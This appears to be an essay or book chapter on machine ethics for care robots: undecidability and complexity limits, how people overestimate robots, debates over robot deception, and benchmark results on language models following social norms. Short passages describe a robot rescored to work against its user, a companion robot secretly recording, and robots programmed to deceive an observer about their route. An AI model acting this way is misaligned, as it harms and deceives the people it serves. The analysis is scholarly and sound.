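Someone could object that nobody should install switch software that could run forever, so Englert and colleagues have the engineer promise that hers always finishes quickly. This version receives a signal, runs P for only as many steps as the signal has digits, and then stops. It sends the trolley at the workers only if P finished within those steps. Every run is short, but a longer signal gives P more time, so some signal will cause a crash if and only if P eventually halts. To establish that the software is safe, the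 robot would have to rule out infinitely many signals.

By trying longer and longer signals, the robot could still eventually expose any harmful program. But it could never prove that a harmless program is safe this way, so an honest engineer might stay in custody forever. The robot could also learn to recognise many kinds of obviously safe code. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases it would get wrong might be rare and artificial. They add that even defining "most" programs is hard, because there are infinitely many and the proportions depend on how one writes them down.

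Here a one-line rule gives the right act in every case, but no program can always apply it. Groff and Symons described a different obstacle when they argued that no rule captures practical wisdom.

The proof matters more to whoever inspects Helen's robot than to the robot's decision about her refused tablet. It doesn't apply directly to that decision because her refusal isn't a computer program. Applied to the robot's own software instead of the switch software, the proof implies that no general test can sort every possible robot program into harmful and harmless. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require manufacturers to supply a specification of what the software should do and a computer-checkable proof that it does so. Checking a finished proof is routine, so this avoids the halting problem. However, regulators would reject some harmless software because nobody could prove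 it safe.

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, an inspector could wait to see which happens. But even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice the inspector would run out of time.

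### Ethical theories and computing time

Suppose a robot tries to find the best course of action by comparing every possible one. If it can choose among 10 acts at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ sequences to compare. At a billion sequences a second, this would take about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need only about three years, but adding three more steps would bring the time back to about 3,200 years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows roughly like this as the problem gets bigger.

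Ethical theories might differ in how much computing they require. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) compared hedonism (which judges acts by pleasure), consequentialism (by their results) and deontology (by duties and rules). He defined the conditions an act must meet to satisfy each theory and analysed how long a computer would need to check them. Hedonism was the least demanding, and the other two were equally hard. According to *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022), he found that both need exponential time in the worst case.

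A group at the University of Freiburg reached a different result for deontology. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, gave each act and each fact about the world a number u for its moral value, negative if it is bad. They then defined when a plan made up of the acts a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ is permissible:

- Under deontology, u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every act in the plan.
- Under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′), where sₙ is the state in which the plan ends and s′ is any state that the agent could have reached.

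A program can check a plan of 20 acts against the deontological condition by looking up 20 numbers. The utilitarian condition requires it to compare the outcome with every alternative, and a world described by only 50 yes-or-no facts can have more than a quadrillion states. Stenseke and Balkenius report that in later work the same group found that the deontological check takes linear time, so doubling the length of the plan doubles the work, and that the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

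The deontological check is fast partly because a person has already judged the actions it evaluates. In the group's version of the trolley problem, a person assigned the value 0 to pulling the lever and −1 to pushing a man off a footbridge. A care robot would need a value for "telling the nurse about the tablet", which might count as keeping Helen safe or as betraying her confidence. Its designers would have to spend time deciding such things in advance so that the program could run quickly.

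Stenseke and Balkenius tested how far rules can reduce the computation needed. They simulated ten situations and gave the results of each possible act a random value between −40 and +40, which the programs could discover only by trying the act. One program tried every act and then compared all the results each time it made a decision. Another accepted the first act that had turned out well, which was much faster but gave worse results. A third searched like the first but saved the best act for each situation as a rule. It eventually chose as well as the first and used one twentieth of the computing resources.

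These simulated situations never changed, so a rule that was right once stayed right. Trying every act was also harmless, since nobody suffered when an act scored −40. A robot couldn't use this method to learn how to treat Helen, because some of the trials would injure her. The experiment still shows that a theory that takes a lot of computation to apply from scratch can take little to follow once someone has worked out the answers. This may partly explain why people rely on moral rules.

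### Learning human behaviour from data

Developers of language-model robots rely instead on training with examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claim to have proved that this can't produce human-like cognition in any feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She needs to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour meets this condition:

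Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. n is the size of the situations, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. So if 5 of 100 behaviours would be human-like, A only has to be right slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

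The proof shows that even this is infeasible by linking it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts all of them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. Computer scientists already consider this problem intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" that people mistake for minds like their own.

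In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the University of Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof changes what D means partway through. D is introduced as the distribution of what people actually do, but the link to Perfect-vs-Chance works only if D can be almost any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers already knew. Human behaviour is a particular thing to learn, and it has a great deal of structure. People playing chess, for example, mostly make legal moves.

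Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio ad absurdum. One could replace human cognition in the proof with the task of sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to sort them, yet computers have learned to. Substituting the task of telling dark pictures from bright ones would likewise "prove" that a computer can't learn to do that.

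Van Rooij and colleagues could try to show that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. For instance, nobody could learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key. But Guerzhoy replies that predicting such messages isn't a natural or interesting task for a learner, and a repaired proof would have to find hard cases that matter. For robots, this would mean showing that decisions like those a nurse makes about her patients are unlearnable in the same way.

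A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions that engineers build into their systems. *Neerlandistiek* (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, summarised the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but practical learning systems are built with such assumptions. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images, and some other structure might suit human conduct. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a structure exists, and he says he hasn't proved that human-like AI is possible.

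His objection seems right, because the original argument needs a premise about human behaviour that it doesn't contain.

### What follows for robots

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage draws a more modest conclusion from such limits. He accepts that building ethics into machines may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it can't guarantee such behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. He also thinks that a complete technical solution wouldn't be enough to ensure good results for society. Robots could still behave very well almost all the time if he is right.

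People face many of the same limits. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's code correctly, but no human inspector has a method that works for all software. A nurse can't compare 10²⁰ sequences of acts before she answers Helen, either. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* similarly argues that working out which long-term risks to prevent may be intractable for "finite agents such as ourselves". Nurses are competent even though they can't always find the best act, so the same failure doesn't by itself make a robot incompetent. A robot could still fail far more often than a nurse, and only tests can show whether it does.

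Engineers can also avoid the general limits by narrowing the task. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how researchers used model checking to give guarantees about an autonomous aircraft's plans, including plans that involved ethical decisions. In model checking, a program goes through the states that a simplified description of the system can reach and tests whether a stated requirement holds in them. The description is small enough for the search to finish. The guarantee depends on the description being accurate, so it may fail if the sensors misreport what is below the aircraft.

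This is harder with a language-model robot, because nobody has a small description of everything it might do. Engineers could still put a simple, verified program between the model and the motors, for instance to stop the arm if a person comes too close. That could protect Helen from a blow, but it wouldn't determine whether the robot should report her refusal. The conduct that engineers can verify most easily often needs the least moral judgement.

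Approximation is the more promising reply for open-ended work. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, yet they beat the best human players. A robot might likewise choose well without finding the best possible act. But computer scientists have proved that even approximating the probabilities in a network of causes and effects is intractable in general. Faster methods exist for networks that contain no probabilities close to zero, but some of the events that matter most in a care home, such as a dangerous reaction to a common drug, are very unlikely on any given night.

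The undecidability result means that no program can judge every possible case of harm correctly, and the complexity results make it unrealistic to calculate consequences perfectly for large problems. Anyone who expects a general guarantee that a robot will act rightly is therefore overestimating it, however good it is. But the results don't establish how often a robot will fail. They are consistent with one mistake in a million decisions or with mistakes half the time, so they don't rule out competence at or above the human level.

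Englert and colleagues worry that governments will misuse their proof by excusing a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. But the proof doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable. It shows that no single program can give the right answer for every piece of switch software. For any one piece, some program does give the right answer, even if all it does is print "detain" or "release".

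## How overestimating a robot is said to cause harm

A robot that often fails does little harm if nobody relies on it. Critics who call overestimation dangerous therefore have to explain how a mistaken opinion about a machine leads to an injury or a loss. Their explanations mostly share a chain of five steps, which might run like this in Helen's care home:

1. Cue: the robot turns its face to Helen when she speaks and answers in a warm voice.
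2. Inference: the manager, who is watching, takes this to mean that the robot understands Helen.
3. Belief: she comes to believe that it would notice if a resident were ill or in distress.
4. Decision: she takes one of the two nurses off the night shift.
5. Harm: Helen falls at three in the morning, the robot doesn't detect it, and the remaining nurse is on another floor.

Any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, the manager might overestimate the robot but still keep both nurses. If each step led to the next half the time, only one cue in sixteen would end in harm. That could still be a lot of harm if many homes bought the robot.

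### From cue to belief

The manager's inference would usually be right about a person, but Malle, Fischer and colleagues explain in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* why it may be wrong about a robot. When a listener follows a speaker's gaze, both are attending to the same thing, which suggests that the listener understands what the speaker means. A robot can follow a gaze with a simple algorithm and no understanding. It can also say "Hi, how are you?" without being able to answer the same question, or even to recognise speech.

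How strongly a cue supports belief in an ability depends on this ratio:

P(cue | ability) / P(cue | no ability)

Suppose 95 percent of people who understand English greet others this way, but only 1 percent of those who don't. The ratio is 95, so the greeting is strong evidence that a stranger understands English. But an engineer can put a recorded greeting into any robot, whether or not it can process speech. A robot that understands English is then about as likely to give the greeting as one that doesn't, so the ratio is close to 1 and the greeting is almost no evidence that the robot understands English.

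People also infer abilities they have seen no sign of. Malle and colleagues expect people to assume that a robot with an advanced skill has the basic skills a person would need for it, and that a robot with one skill has others that usually go with it in people. In their example, a robot can entertain or tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy, which parents would rightly expect a human tutor to notice.

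The greeting example is dated, since a language-model robot can usually answer the question, but the example of the choking child still applies. A language-model robot might correctly explain first aid for choking and still fail to recognise choking through its camera. Because it can talk about almost anything, people may credit it with far more abilities than they would a robot with ten recorded sentences.

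A robot's body adds further cues. SoftBank gave Pepper arms that seem to gesture and a head that seems to follow people, and mentioned an "emotional engine" in its marketing. According to Malle and colleagues, Pepper had no programmed model of emotion, only some prepared sentences meant to be cute or funny. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) add that people tend to respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, possibly because humans evolved to notice things that move by themselves.

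Some of these responses may not depend on belief. Malle and colleagues describe a study in which people took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after hearing that it was a wax figure. Berzuk and colleagues therefore doubt that informing people is always enough. The manager might say that the robot understands very little but still feel comfortable leaving it in charge. The cue would then affect her decision directly, and correcting her beliefs wouldn't prevent the harm.

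### Robots that seem to care or to understand

In a 2021 paper with Noel Sharkey, *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Amanda Sharkey returned to the claim that overestimating robots is dangerous. The paper distinguishes the risks of robots that seem to care about people from those of robots that seem to understand them.

If a robot seems to care, a child may treat it as a friend and tell it secrets, unaware that a company could use them to sell her things. She may come to prefer a companion that always agrees with her and puts up with her selfishness, and so get less practice at the give and take of friendship. An older person may neglect other people for the robot. His relatives may see how fond he is of it, conclude that he has company, and visit less often, so he suffers from their mistake. These people anthropomorphise the robot, but they often overestimate it too.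 For instance, the child wrongly expects it to keep her secret.

If a robot seems to understand, people may let it make decisions it can't make well. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that looks after children and has to keep them from hurting themselves. It would need to distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster. A developer might anticipate the toaster, but not everything else a child could do. A robot that uses a language model would probably connect scissors, toasters and electric shocks without a rule about them, so the example is weaker than it was in 2021. But the lack of explicit rules also makes it harder to list the situations the robot would get wrong.

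Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about classrooms, where a robot might have to judge whether a child is misbehaving or is ready to learn. Many teachers are clear that robots can't replace them, while education authorities may be less sure, especially when staff are short or budgets shrink. But an authority that can't afford teachers might buy robots even if it knows how little they understand. The children would be just as badly off, and telling the authority about the robots' limits wouldn't help.

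When a false belief drives the decision, a small error can have a large effect. Malle and colleagues give the example of cars that drive themselves most of the time. People either drive or become passengers, who read and take naps. Someone who thinks a car can handle everything, when it can handle only nearly everything, may stop watching the road and be unable to take over in time. A care home manager faces a similar all-or-nothing choice about whether to keep the second nurse in the building.

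The most serious harm the paper describes is to babies whom robots look after for long periods, and the evidence for it is indirect. Sharkey and Sharkey say they can only speculate, because an experiment would be unethical. They cite Harry Harlow's experiments, in which young rhesus monkeys had only artificial "mothers" of wire or cloth for company. They also cite reports of attachment disorders among children in Romanian orphanages who had been deprived of human interaction.

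The cases of the monkeys and the orphans are good evidence that the young suffer badly without a living carer, but they reveal little about the effects of a robot that a child plays with for an hour a day. They also can't show that overestimation causes harm, since overestimating a machine played no part in either case. At most they support the last step of the chain, in the extreme case where a robot replaces human care almost completely. A decade earlier, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, acknowledged that nobody was yet promoting total childcare by robots, though they saw signs that it was coming. Unlike the monkeys' wire frame, a robot also responds to a child, and nobody knows how much difference that would make.

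### Whether robots deceive people

Sharkey and Sharkey consider deception from the perspective of whoever is deceived, so they call these false impressions deception even when nobody intended them. For example, some lizards and birds feign death when a predator threatens them, a deception that evolved without anyone intending it. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia. The makers designed the dolls as toys, but some residents believe they are real babies, try to feed them and even give up their own beds for them. Similarly, the makers of Paro wanted a soothing object that would remind people of a pet, but it gave some people the illusion that it was sentient. Sharkey and Sharkey don't think all such deception is wrong. They judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society, and they hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen.

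Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, criticise a set of British principles for robotics, one of which forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper hold that deception means deliberately creating a false belief, and that a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into thinking the robot is a real human or animal. They argue that using the robot seal Paro involves no deception, because it can comfort people who know it isn't a real seal. In their view, deception is wrong only if the deceiver is manipulating someone for the deceiver's own ends.

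The definition affects how much to blame the manufacturer, but not how the harm happens. Helen falls whether or not anyone meant the manager to overestimate the robot. Intent still affects the danger, because a company that profits from this overestimation has a reason to strengthen the cues that encourage it.

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares a social robot to a magic show. The designer, the machine and the user create the illusion together, and the user may know that it is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people who know something about robotics may recognize the trick, but think young children and older people with cognitive impairments are less likely to. *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* adopts Coeckelbergh's framework but still concludes that a robot is deceptive if it appears able to hold a humanlike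 conversation and can't. The manager can also know that a robot's affection is an act without knowing how often it will detect a fall.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that critics have treated several different things as one. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the usual expectations about that signal, and when this serves some further purpose of the robot's or of a third party. He distinguishes three forms:

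- External state deception, in which the signal is about the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might mislead a patient about her health to sell her treatment.
- Superficial state deception, in which the signal suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks. Critics usually have this form in mind when a robot expresses affection.
- Hidden state deception, in which the signal conceals an ability that the robot has. For example, it might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

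Danaher argues that the superficial form usually isn't deception, based on a position he calls ethical behaviourism. His partner can judge whether he loves her only by what he does, and he thinks people should judge robots by the same evidence. On this view, if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, people are justified in treating it as though it does. Danaher makes no claim about what is going on inside it. Véliz, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks machines feel.

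But Danaher requires the behaviour to be both consistent and complete. To conclude that a robot can see, an observer would have to check whether its gaze follows people around the room, or whether it can describe what they are wearing. Painted eyes would not be enough. This brings him close to Sharkey and Sharkey on competence. By his standard, a robot that listens attentively to Helen at supper but ignores her fall that night is inconsistent, and the manager misjudged the robot because she had seen it only at supper.

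Danaher accepts that people jump to conclusions in this way. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, thinks the problem is more fundamental, because people who project human qualities onto machines can easily misjudge whether a machine behaves as a human would. Danaher's claim that robots can be genuine friends is also disputed. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, rejects several philosophers' attempt to defend such friendships using Erving Goffman's sociology.

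Danaher worries most about hidden state deception. He regards it as a form of betrayal when it damages what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a thick relation, such as family or friendship, which depends on a shared history and carries duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a companion invites its users into such a relation, so Danaher thinks the robot should be held to those duties. A user whose companion secretly records her has underestimated one of its abilities and overestimated its loyalty, and she is harmed because she makes both mistakes at once.

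The harms that Sharkey and Sharkey describe mostly don't depend on whether "deception" is the right word. Even if Danaher is right that Helen isn't deceived about the robot's affection, her daughter might still visit less because of the robot.

### Misleading words

People can also form expectations of a robot from the words others use for it, before they have seen it do anything. Noel Sharkey, writing about autonomous weapons, has called terms such as "ethical" and "humane" linguistic Trojan horses, because they bring in ideas about human judgement that don't apply to the software. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he identifies misunderstandings about the limits of robots as a major obstacle to preventing such weapons, and he attributes these misunderstandings partly to a mythical narrative. In the care home, a salesman might tell the manager that the robot is "ethical",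 or that it checks four rules before it reports a missed tablet. The second description would prompt the manager to ask what happens when none of the rules fits.

Placani argues that anthropomorphic language is both hype and a fallacy. It is hype because it exaggerates what systems can do. One researcher, for example, described his robot vacuum cleaner as friendly and gave it four emotions, including desperation. The fallacy can be a factual error, as in "My car is angry at me", or a bad inference, as in "The robot is friendly because it waved at me". She says the fallacy distorts judgements about a machine's character, its moral status, its responsibility and whether to trust it.

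Placani's point about character explains how calling a robot kind could lead people to overestimate it. People use character to predict future conduct, so someone who calls a robot kind because of what it did today will expect it to be kind tomorrow, even in situations where nobody has tried it. Placani notes that the conclusion may still be true even though the fallacy makes the reasoning faulty. The manager might trust the robot for a bad reason and turn out to be right about it.

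One of Placani's examples of people attributing empathy to a chatbot is weaker than she suggests. She cites a study of 195 patient questions in which health professionals rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5 percent of physicians' answers. The professionals were rating the answers, and a person can find an answer empathetic without thinking that its author felt anything.

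Some evidence from cars suggests that names matter. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated Teslas, whose driver assistance is called "auto-pilot", more than comparable cars from other brands. Other manufacturers chose names such as "Traffic Jam Assist". But Tesla also differs from its competitors in reputation and advertising, so comparing brands can't show how much of the difference comes from the name. To measure that, an experiment would have to give the same car different names.

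### Displaced responsibility

Describing robots as agents may also change whom people blame. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argue that calling computer systems moral agents is dangerous if it obscures the people who make and use them. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that humanising robots leads individuals and institutions to misallocate responsibility and resources. Placani lists owners, developers and governments among those who could escape blame they deserve.

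Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a study in which Ronald Arkin reported that robots had deceived an observer about which route they had taken. A programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand, so Sharkey and Sharkey say that the programmer, not the robots, was responsible for the deception.

Misplaced blame would cause the same chain of events to happen again. Suppose an inquiry into Helen's fall concludes only that the robot made a poor decision. The manager and the manufacturer then leave the staffing plan and the brochure unchanged, and another resident falls a few months later.

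People can, however, call something an agent and still hold somebody else responsible for what it does. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, even though the employees are moral agents. An inquiry could likewise find that the robot decided badly and that the manager should never have left the decision to it. The danger that Johnson and Miller describe therefore depends on how people assign blame after an accident, which their argument about words can't establish.

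### Expecting too little

Distrusting a robot can also cause harm, since whether the robot does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the night robot detects 8 in 10 falls, and the only alternative is a nurse who walks the corridor once an hour. A manager who refuses the robot because it understands nothing may leave some residents on the floor for longer.

Sharkey and Sharkey themselves cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people. Berzuk and colleagues describe a study in which an autistic child spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The child showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than he did in class, and he made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. One short session with one child is very weak evidence of benefit. The study's researchers also noted the risk that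 children might become permanently attached to the robot or prefer it to people.

Sharkey and Sharkey want sensitive uses of robots, including the care of babies and vulnerable older people, to be prohibited until the manufacturer provides convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must. This would prevent some harm, but it would also keep out helpful robots whose benefit hasn't yet been proven, and small manufacturers might never be able to afford the proof.

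Overestimating robots can lead people to underestimate them later. Malle and colleagues warn that a few oversold robots could cause serious harm, destroy public trust and prompt regulation that deprives people of genuine benefits. If so, even people who care mainly about robots' benefits have reason to want accurate expectations.

### What would refute each link

Philosophers have argued for this causal chain much more than they have tested it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) found 22 eligible papers published since 2021 on the ethics of treating chatbots as human. Only six reported empirical studies. The papers cover chatbots without bodies, and they don't support a general verdict for or against making such systems humanlike.

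Whether an unintended illusion counts as deception depends partly on how deception is defined, and how to weigh an older person's comfort against her false belief depends on values. The four links between the steps are empirical, and researchers have studied them through surveys and experiments on what people believe about robots, experiments on whether people follow robots, and records of robots in use.

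| Link | What has to be true | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue to inference | People take a face, a voice or a word as a sign of an ability that the robot may lack | People draw no such inference, or robots that show the cue nearly always have the ability |
| Inference to belief | The impression lasts and becomes an expectation about real tasks | The success rates that people expect match the actual ones, at least once they have used the robot for a while |
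| Belief to decision | People delegate more to a robot because they expect more of it | Deployers who know the actual success rate delegate just as much as those who overestimate it |
| Decision to harm | People fare worse than they would have done without the robot | Residents of homes that rely on the robot do as well as residents of similar homes that don't |

Residents could still come to harm even if one link were refuted. For example, people's beliefs about robots might be accurate, but a robot's friendly face might still lead them to rely on it too much. Overestimation would not explain the harm in that case, so better information would be the wrong remedy.

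## Tests of ethical and social competence in robots

Measuring how much a care home manager overestimates a robot requires knowing how often the robot succeeds. Researchers first tested simple systems that followed a few hand-written rules. For robots that use language models, they mostly test the model that does the planning, often without using a robot.

### The hand-built ethical robots

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu described a small wheeled robot that could keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. The rescuer used an onboard simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict what each possible move would do to itself and to the others, then made the move with the best score. A fall scored very badly, so the rescuer would leave its own route and drive into the path of a robot heading for the hole.

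The rescuing robot worked well when it had only one other robot to save. When two headed for the hole at once, both fell in on 14 of 33 runs. The rescuer kept recalculating as the robots moved, and a small change could make the other rescue look better, so it turned back and forth until it was too late to save either. A rule that favoured finishing the rescue it had begun would probably have helped.

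Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then showed how easily such a robot could be made harmful. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), their robot helped a player in a shell game, where the player has to guess which cup hides the prize. The robot predicted the player's choice and stepped in if the player was about to lose. By changing how the robot scored the predicted outcomes, they made it compete with the player, or even work against the player, because a robot that can predict what will hurt someone can use that prediction to harm them as well as protect them.

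Susan and Michael Anderson's medicine robot chooses between waiting, reminding the patient and notifying a clinician. Someone first tells it when the dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The program turns this into scores for how far each option would prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The harm score rises as time passes. The Andersons used machine learning to derive a principle from a few cases on which ethicists agreed, and this principle determines when the harm outweighs the patient's wishes. If Helen refused a vitamin, the robot could leave her alone, but if she refused a heart drug, it would eventually notify a clinician. It cannot represent her dizziness or her request about her daughter.

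Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program that checks each attack a military robot proposes before the weapon can fire. It permits an attack only if its rules require one and none of them prohibits it. It then looks for the weapon and aim that will do the least damage to civilians. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was protected. The simulation had supplied the relevant facts, including that the site was a cemetery. The demonstration didn't test whether the robot could tell fighters from mourners by itself, as it would have to on a real battlefield.

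### Unspoken norms

Each of these systems made only one kind of decision, whereas a language-model robot will attempt almost any task, usually without anyone reminding it to be polite. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested how current models behave under those conditions. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, each with a goal that a robot could reach politely or rudely. In one task, the robot has to ask for directions when some people nearby are deep in conversation and someone else is free.

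The model receives a first-person picture of the scene, a copy in which every object has a number, the goal, and a list of actions such as waiting, speaking to someone or picking something up. It answers with a short plan. One program checks whether the plan reaches the goal, and another checks every step against the norm. A robot that crosses the road beside the zebra crossing therefore fails on the norm even if it arrives safely. Let gᵢ be 1 if the plan for scene i reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let nᵢ be the same for the norm. For N scenes, the scores are:

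goal rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

norm rate = (1/N) Σ nᵢ

joint rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢnᵢ

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each made plans for all 550 scenes. When given no hint about norms, they reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 percent.

If the manager watches such a robot finish about two tasks in three and assumes that it is polite equally often, she would overestimate its politeness by 67.4 − 24.7 = 42.7 percentage points. Only experiments on people can show how many would make that assumption.

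An earlier version of the paper had slightly different totals (67.3 and 26.4 percent) and gives more detail. In that version, 21.8 percent of the plans reached the goal and also followed the norm. So even a plan that reached its goal was polite only about a third of the time (21.8 / 67.3). One can also calculate how much the manager learns about a robot's manners from seeing it finish a task, using the same kind of ratio as for the robot that greets people:

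P(goal reached | norm followed) / P(goal reached | norm broken) ≈ 0.83 / 0.62 ≈ 1.3

This is close to 1, so a finished task is very weak evidence of good manners.

Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable planner, was also the easiest to overestimate. It reached 77.3 percent of its goals and followed 26.7 percent of the norms, a gap of about 51 points. The other two models averaged about 62 and 26 percent, a gap of 36 points, based on subtracting Gemini's results from the totals. Gemini was clearly better at reaching goals but hardly better at following norms, so a manager who replaced one of the other models with it could easily become more overconfident.

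The results varied greatly between tasks. This table gives the share of plans that followed the norm, averaged over the three models. A broad reminder was a general instruction such as "Please follow traffic rules", while the specific rule told the model what to do in that kind of scene.

| Task | No hint | Broad reminder | Specific rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
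| Giving way | 56.7% | 86.0% | 98.7% |
| Respecting belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Crossing the road properly | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Approaching someone before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
| Turning off the tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Giving an elder priority | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
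| Putting a shared object back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

Some of the low scores may be unfair to the models. In the dish task, the instruction is only that the model is hungry and wants to eat the bread on the table, but the model fails unless its plan also includes washing up. Many people would wash the plate later. Another task is to mop a floor, and the model fails unless it puts the mop back. Without these two tasks, the goal rate is about 68 percent and the norm rate about 32 percent. The gap shrinks to 36 points, which is still large.

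The models are also judged against a rule that the designers wrote for each task, rather than against how often people follow it. A sample plan proves that each scene is solvable. If people in the same simulation followed the norm 60 percent of the time, the models would still look bad, but less so than they do against a perfect score. Norms also differ between cultures, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes may not represent some of them well.

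To find out why the models failed, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. One was a description of the relevant parts of the scene, such as several people standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. Another was five general norms that a search program retrieved from a collection of more than 150,000. The last was a hint from a small model they had trained to predict from the picture which norm might apply.

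| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Norm followed | Goal reached | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 77.3% | 24.2% |
| Broad reminder | 49.3% | 78.4% | 41.6% |
| Specific rule | 70.7% | 71.6% | 56.5% |
| Description of the scene | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved norms | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
| Hint from the small model | 50.0% | 76.2% | 46.7% |

Giving Gemini general norms did not help, while describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models know the norms well enough and mostly fail to notice that one applies. This is plausible, but the descriptions did more than describe the scene. The people who wrote them already knew which norm was at stake, so mentioning the line also indicated that it mattered. For the private rooms, the description even included an instruction to consider whether to enter although the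 bedroom door was open. That comes close to stating the rule, and in those scenes Gemini followed the norm 94 percent of the time.

It then reached the goal while following the norm in only 20 percent of those scenes, because it stayed out of the bedroom without finding another way to fetch the ball. This also happened more widely. Zhao and colleagues counted 757 failures in which a model given no hint ignored the norm, and 111 in which it followed the norm but did not reach the goal. When the models were given the specific rule, the counts were 204 and 380. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the failures, and found no mistakes when they checked 50 from each condition by hand. A care robot with this fault might correctly stop at Helen's closed door with her glasses, then put them down in the corridor and leave.

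The simulation is also easier than a real job in some ways. The models choose from a list of actions like "take the object", and the simulator carries them out. A real robot with a polite plan might still brush against Helen's arm or block her way to the bathroom. The plans are very short, so nobody in the scene has time to object, change their mind or start crying. Many scenes also put the model in the place of a person who gets hungry or tired from shopping. Respect for an elder then means giving up a seat, which a robot doesn't need. The model might treat the elder differently if the prompt described it as a machine.

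### Discrimination and dangerous instructions

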